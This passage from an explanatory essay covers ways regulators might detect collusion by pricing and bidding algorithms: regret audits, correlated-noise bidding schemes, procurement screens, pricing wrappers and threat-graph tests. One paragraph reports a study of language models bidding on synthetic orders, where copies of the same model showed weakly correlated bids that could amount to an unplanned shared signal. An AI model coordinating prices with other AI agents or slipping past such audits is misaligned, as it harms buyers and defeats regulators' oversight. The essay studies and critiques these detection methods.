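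The high prices here don't depend on threats, because the optimiser's lottery never reacts to anything. They also don't come from a failure to optimise if the learner has vanishing calibrated regret, because neither seller can then gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Many economists attribute high prices to one or the other, and reserve the word "collusion" for those that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other.

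Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the optimiser, and it would, by a wide margin. The learner nearly always charges just under 1, so the optimiser could have earned almost 1 per round by slightly undercutting it every time. Its regret is therefore about 0.63 per round, and is at least 0.26 for any assumed cost between 0 and 1.

The reply works only if the regulator audits every seller, because the learner would pass perfectly while posting almost the monopoly price. A rule that covers only pricing algorithms might not apply to the optimiser, since a shopkeeper could draw its prices at random by hand, without software. A regulator that audits only the largest seller, or only the customers of one software company, cannot conclude from a pass that the market is competitive.

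High prices in this market depend on the two sellers using different strategies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based learners. They also extend their main result to markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some buyers, provided that buyers are sensitive enough to price.

The simplest version of the strategy does not raise seller 2's earnings in the running example because demand changes too gradually with price. If seller 1 always gives its best reply, seller 2 earns 0.1142 at its competitive price of 0.55, but only 0.112 if it commits to 0.60, and less at any higher price.

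### A shared signal in noisy bids

Even auditing everyone may not catch the secretly coordinated bidders that Xu and colleagues studied in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Honest bids vary in ways that an outsider cannot explain. The colluding bidders keep the same amount of variation but make their bids rise and fall together. They each compute the same random number from a shared secret key and public information about the round, so they don't need to exchange messages.

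Each bidder's own bids look exactly as they would under honest bidding, but the auctioneer earns less. Suppose two bids are uniform between 0 and 1. The higher one averages 2/3 if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they are always equal, so the auctioneer loses a quarter of its revenue. Xu and colleagues studied only auctions, but buyers who pick the cheaper of two posted prices lose in the same way. If those prices are also uniform between 0 and 1, the lower one averages 1/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they are equal.

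The scheme is not an equilibrium. In the paper's two-bidder model, when the secret signal raises the rival's bid, a bidder's best reply is to raise its own by half as much, but under the scheme it raises its bid by the full amount. An honest bidder's random variation is unrelated to its rival's, so its best reply is not to vary its bid at all. It is therefore twice as far from its best bid as the colluding bidder, and because losses grow with the square of the distance, it loses four times as much. The calculated possible gain from bidding optimally fell from 0.0193 per round with independent variation to 0.0047 with almost perfectly shared variation.

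Xu and colleagues checked this result with split samples. They tested four strengths of coupling in each of eight set-ups, which varied in the number of bidders, the amount of noise, the distribution of values and the estimation method. The colluding bidders had less regret than the honest ones in all 32 cases. At a moderate noise level, honest bidders had a regret of 0.0084, and strongly coupled bidders had 0.0060 less.

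These simulations support, but do not prove, the conjecture that colluding bidders never have more regret than honest ones. The conjecture also requires the variation in honest bids to come from costly mistakes. If honest bids vary because bidders make good use of private information, honest bidders' regret will be close to zero and a strict threshold could expose the collusion. Xu and colleagues studied 77,684 bids in Ethereum's auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions. Public information left 44.5 percent of the variation between bidders unexplained, but we can't tell from this how much of the unexplained variation was error.

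Requiring sellers to draw their prices with verifiable random numbers would partly protect a pricing audit against sellers who coordinate their draws. The regulator would have to give each seller a different number, because a shared one would itself correlate the draws. Sellers could still let a secret signal influence the probabilities they record before each draw.

Language models might share a signal without anyone planning it. Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid on synthetic orders, giving each model three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain and measured the correlation between what remained. At low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, the correlation was 0.053 between two copies of the same model (95 percent interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between different models.

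This is weak evidence of a practical problem. The correlation is far below 0.3, the lowest coupling strength in the regret simulations, and the interval included zero at the other four temperatures. The models were mostly small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The experiment also measured correlation rather than regret, so it does not show that these agents would pass an audit.

Comparing bidders with one another easily exposed the scheme in simulations, but in the Ethereum data, lawful bidders' behavior was often correlated too. Even after Xu and colleagues removed pairs that they knew shared an operator, the most correlated 5 percent of pairs had correlations above 0.81. That threshold fell to 0.50 when they also filtered for bids submitted at nearly the same time. They suggest that regulators instead count the independent decision-makers in a market. In one day's data, grouping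 40 bidding identities into 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

### Tests that rely less on estimated sales

A pricing log doesn't show what a seller would have earned at other prices, but in a procurement auction the rules mostly determine this. If three firms bid 100, 103 and 110 for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, the bids show that the second firm would have won at 99. Chassang and Ortner, with two co-authors, used this principle to build a statistical screen for uncompetitive bidding. As Hartline and colleagues explain, the screen lets costs change from one auction to the next, but it considers only proportional changes to a firm's bids, whereas calibrated regret allows any replacement. The screen also requires every firm's bids. For posted prices, where buyers compare different products, the regulator would have to add assumptions about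 demand.

Chassang and Ortner describe a related screen for firms that have legitimate reasons to think ahead. It tests for bid rotation, in which firms take turns winning. If a tiny change in a bid has only a tiny effect on a firm's future, firms that narrowly win and firms that narrowly lose should have similar backlogs. If the narrow winner is usually the firm with the smaller backlog, the firms are probably taking turns. The test could miss a cartel that divides contracts in some other way.

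Chassang and Ortner also propose a way to prevent collusion. Each firm would run its pricing program inside a "wrapper", a second program that decides whether to post the recommended price. The wrapper tracks how much more the firm would have earned, at each level of cost, by replacing one price with another or by following the recommendation. These missed gains are the firm's regrets, and known algorithms can shrink all of them toward zero. If the pricing program does better than any fixed price at each cost level, the wrapper will eventually follow it most of the time.

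The regulator would have to verify that the firm runs the wrapper and enters its true costs, but would not have to inspect the pricing program or estimate regret from a log. The counterfactual problem would remain, because the wrapper must experiment with prices to learn what they would earn. Chassang and Ortner note that the guarantee holds only in the long run, and they leave open how long that takes in a realistic market and how to allow for legitimate future motives. All competitors would also need wrappers, because an unwrapped rival could lead a single wrapped seller to near-monopoly prices.

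Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for threats instead of measuring regret. Their auditor records what two frozen pricing programs would charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round. Each pair leads to another, and eventually to the prices that the programs settle on. If the programs punish price cuts, most routes back to those prices should pass through a punishment stage. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this with maximum betweenness, which is the largest number of starting pairs whose routes pass through any one intermediate pair, and attractor in-degree, which is the number of pairs that lead directly to the settled prices.

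They compared both measures with a collusion index based on profits, which is 0 at competitive prices and 1 at monopoly prices. These are the correlations:

| Policies | Pairs of policies | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equilibria of a three-price game | 101 | 0.94 | −0.83 |
| Q-learning with 15 prices | 1,800 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Decentralised Q-learning with 5 prices | 600 | 0.66 | −0.41 |
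| Q-learning, half of it rematched with new rivals | 1,000 | 0.69 | −0.60 |

The correlations are strong enough to help a regulator decide what to investigate. But a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no general cutoff for calling a pair of programs collusive.

Their method needs no sales data, costs or demand estimates, but it does need access to both sellers' programs. With 19 prices and a memory of one round, the auditor has 361 price histories to test, and a memory of two rounds raises this to 130,321. The method does not yet cover programs that randomise or keep learning. It can also miss "grim trigger" strategies, which respond to a price cut by charging competitive prices forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classes as competitive contain a collusive outcome of this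 kind.

The method would also fail to detect the Q-learning sellers in Hartline and colleagues' simulation. Those programs have no memory of the rival's price, so once frozen they would post 0.60 and 0.65 whatever the previous round's prices were. Every pair of prices would lead straight to the collusive pair, a pattern Eschenbaum and Meylahn associate with competition. A regret audit with the right cost and enough data would detect both these sellers and grim-trigger sellers. A regulator with access to the programs could use both methods, since a failed regret audit and a clear punishment stage are much better evidence of collusion together than either is alone.

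### From simulations to real sellers

Hartline and colleagues tested their audit on simulated sellers, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested theirs on simulated policies. The field evidence on regret described earlier comes from advertising auctions, where the researchers were not looking for collusion and could work out what other bids would have earned. We can therefore learn little from it about how well the estimate works on a pricing log.

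Some governments have regulated pricing more directly than an audit would. San Francisco, for example, has banned algorithmic rent-setting. Enforcing the ban requires no pricing log, but Hartline and colleagues object that it also excludes software that would make the market more competitive.

Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic research links this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion, and their simulations suggest that simultaneous updates make collusion easier. The rule would also make a regret audit impractical, because each station would produce only 365 rounds a year. Of the log lengths calculated earlier for a reliable verdict, the shortest was about 70 million rounds, which a station would need more than 190,000 years to produce.

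Germany made petrol prices more transparent without fixing when stations could change them, and Conjeaud and colleagues report that competition increased. Even there, a station that drew a new price every minute would need more than 130 years to collect 70 million rounds. A chain of 1,000 stations that drew new prices every hour could collect that many in eight years if the regulator could treat each station's hour as a separate round. That would require the stations to have the same costs and to be too far apart to take customers from one another.
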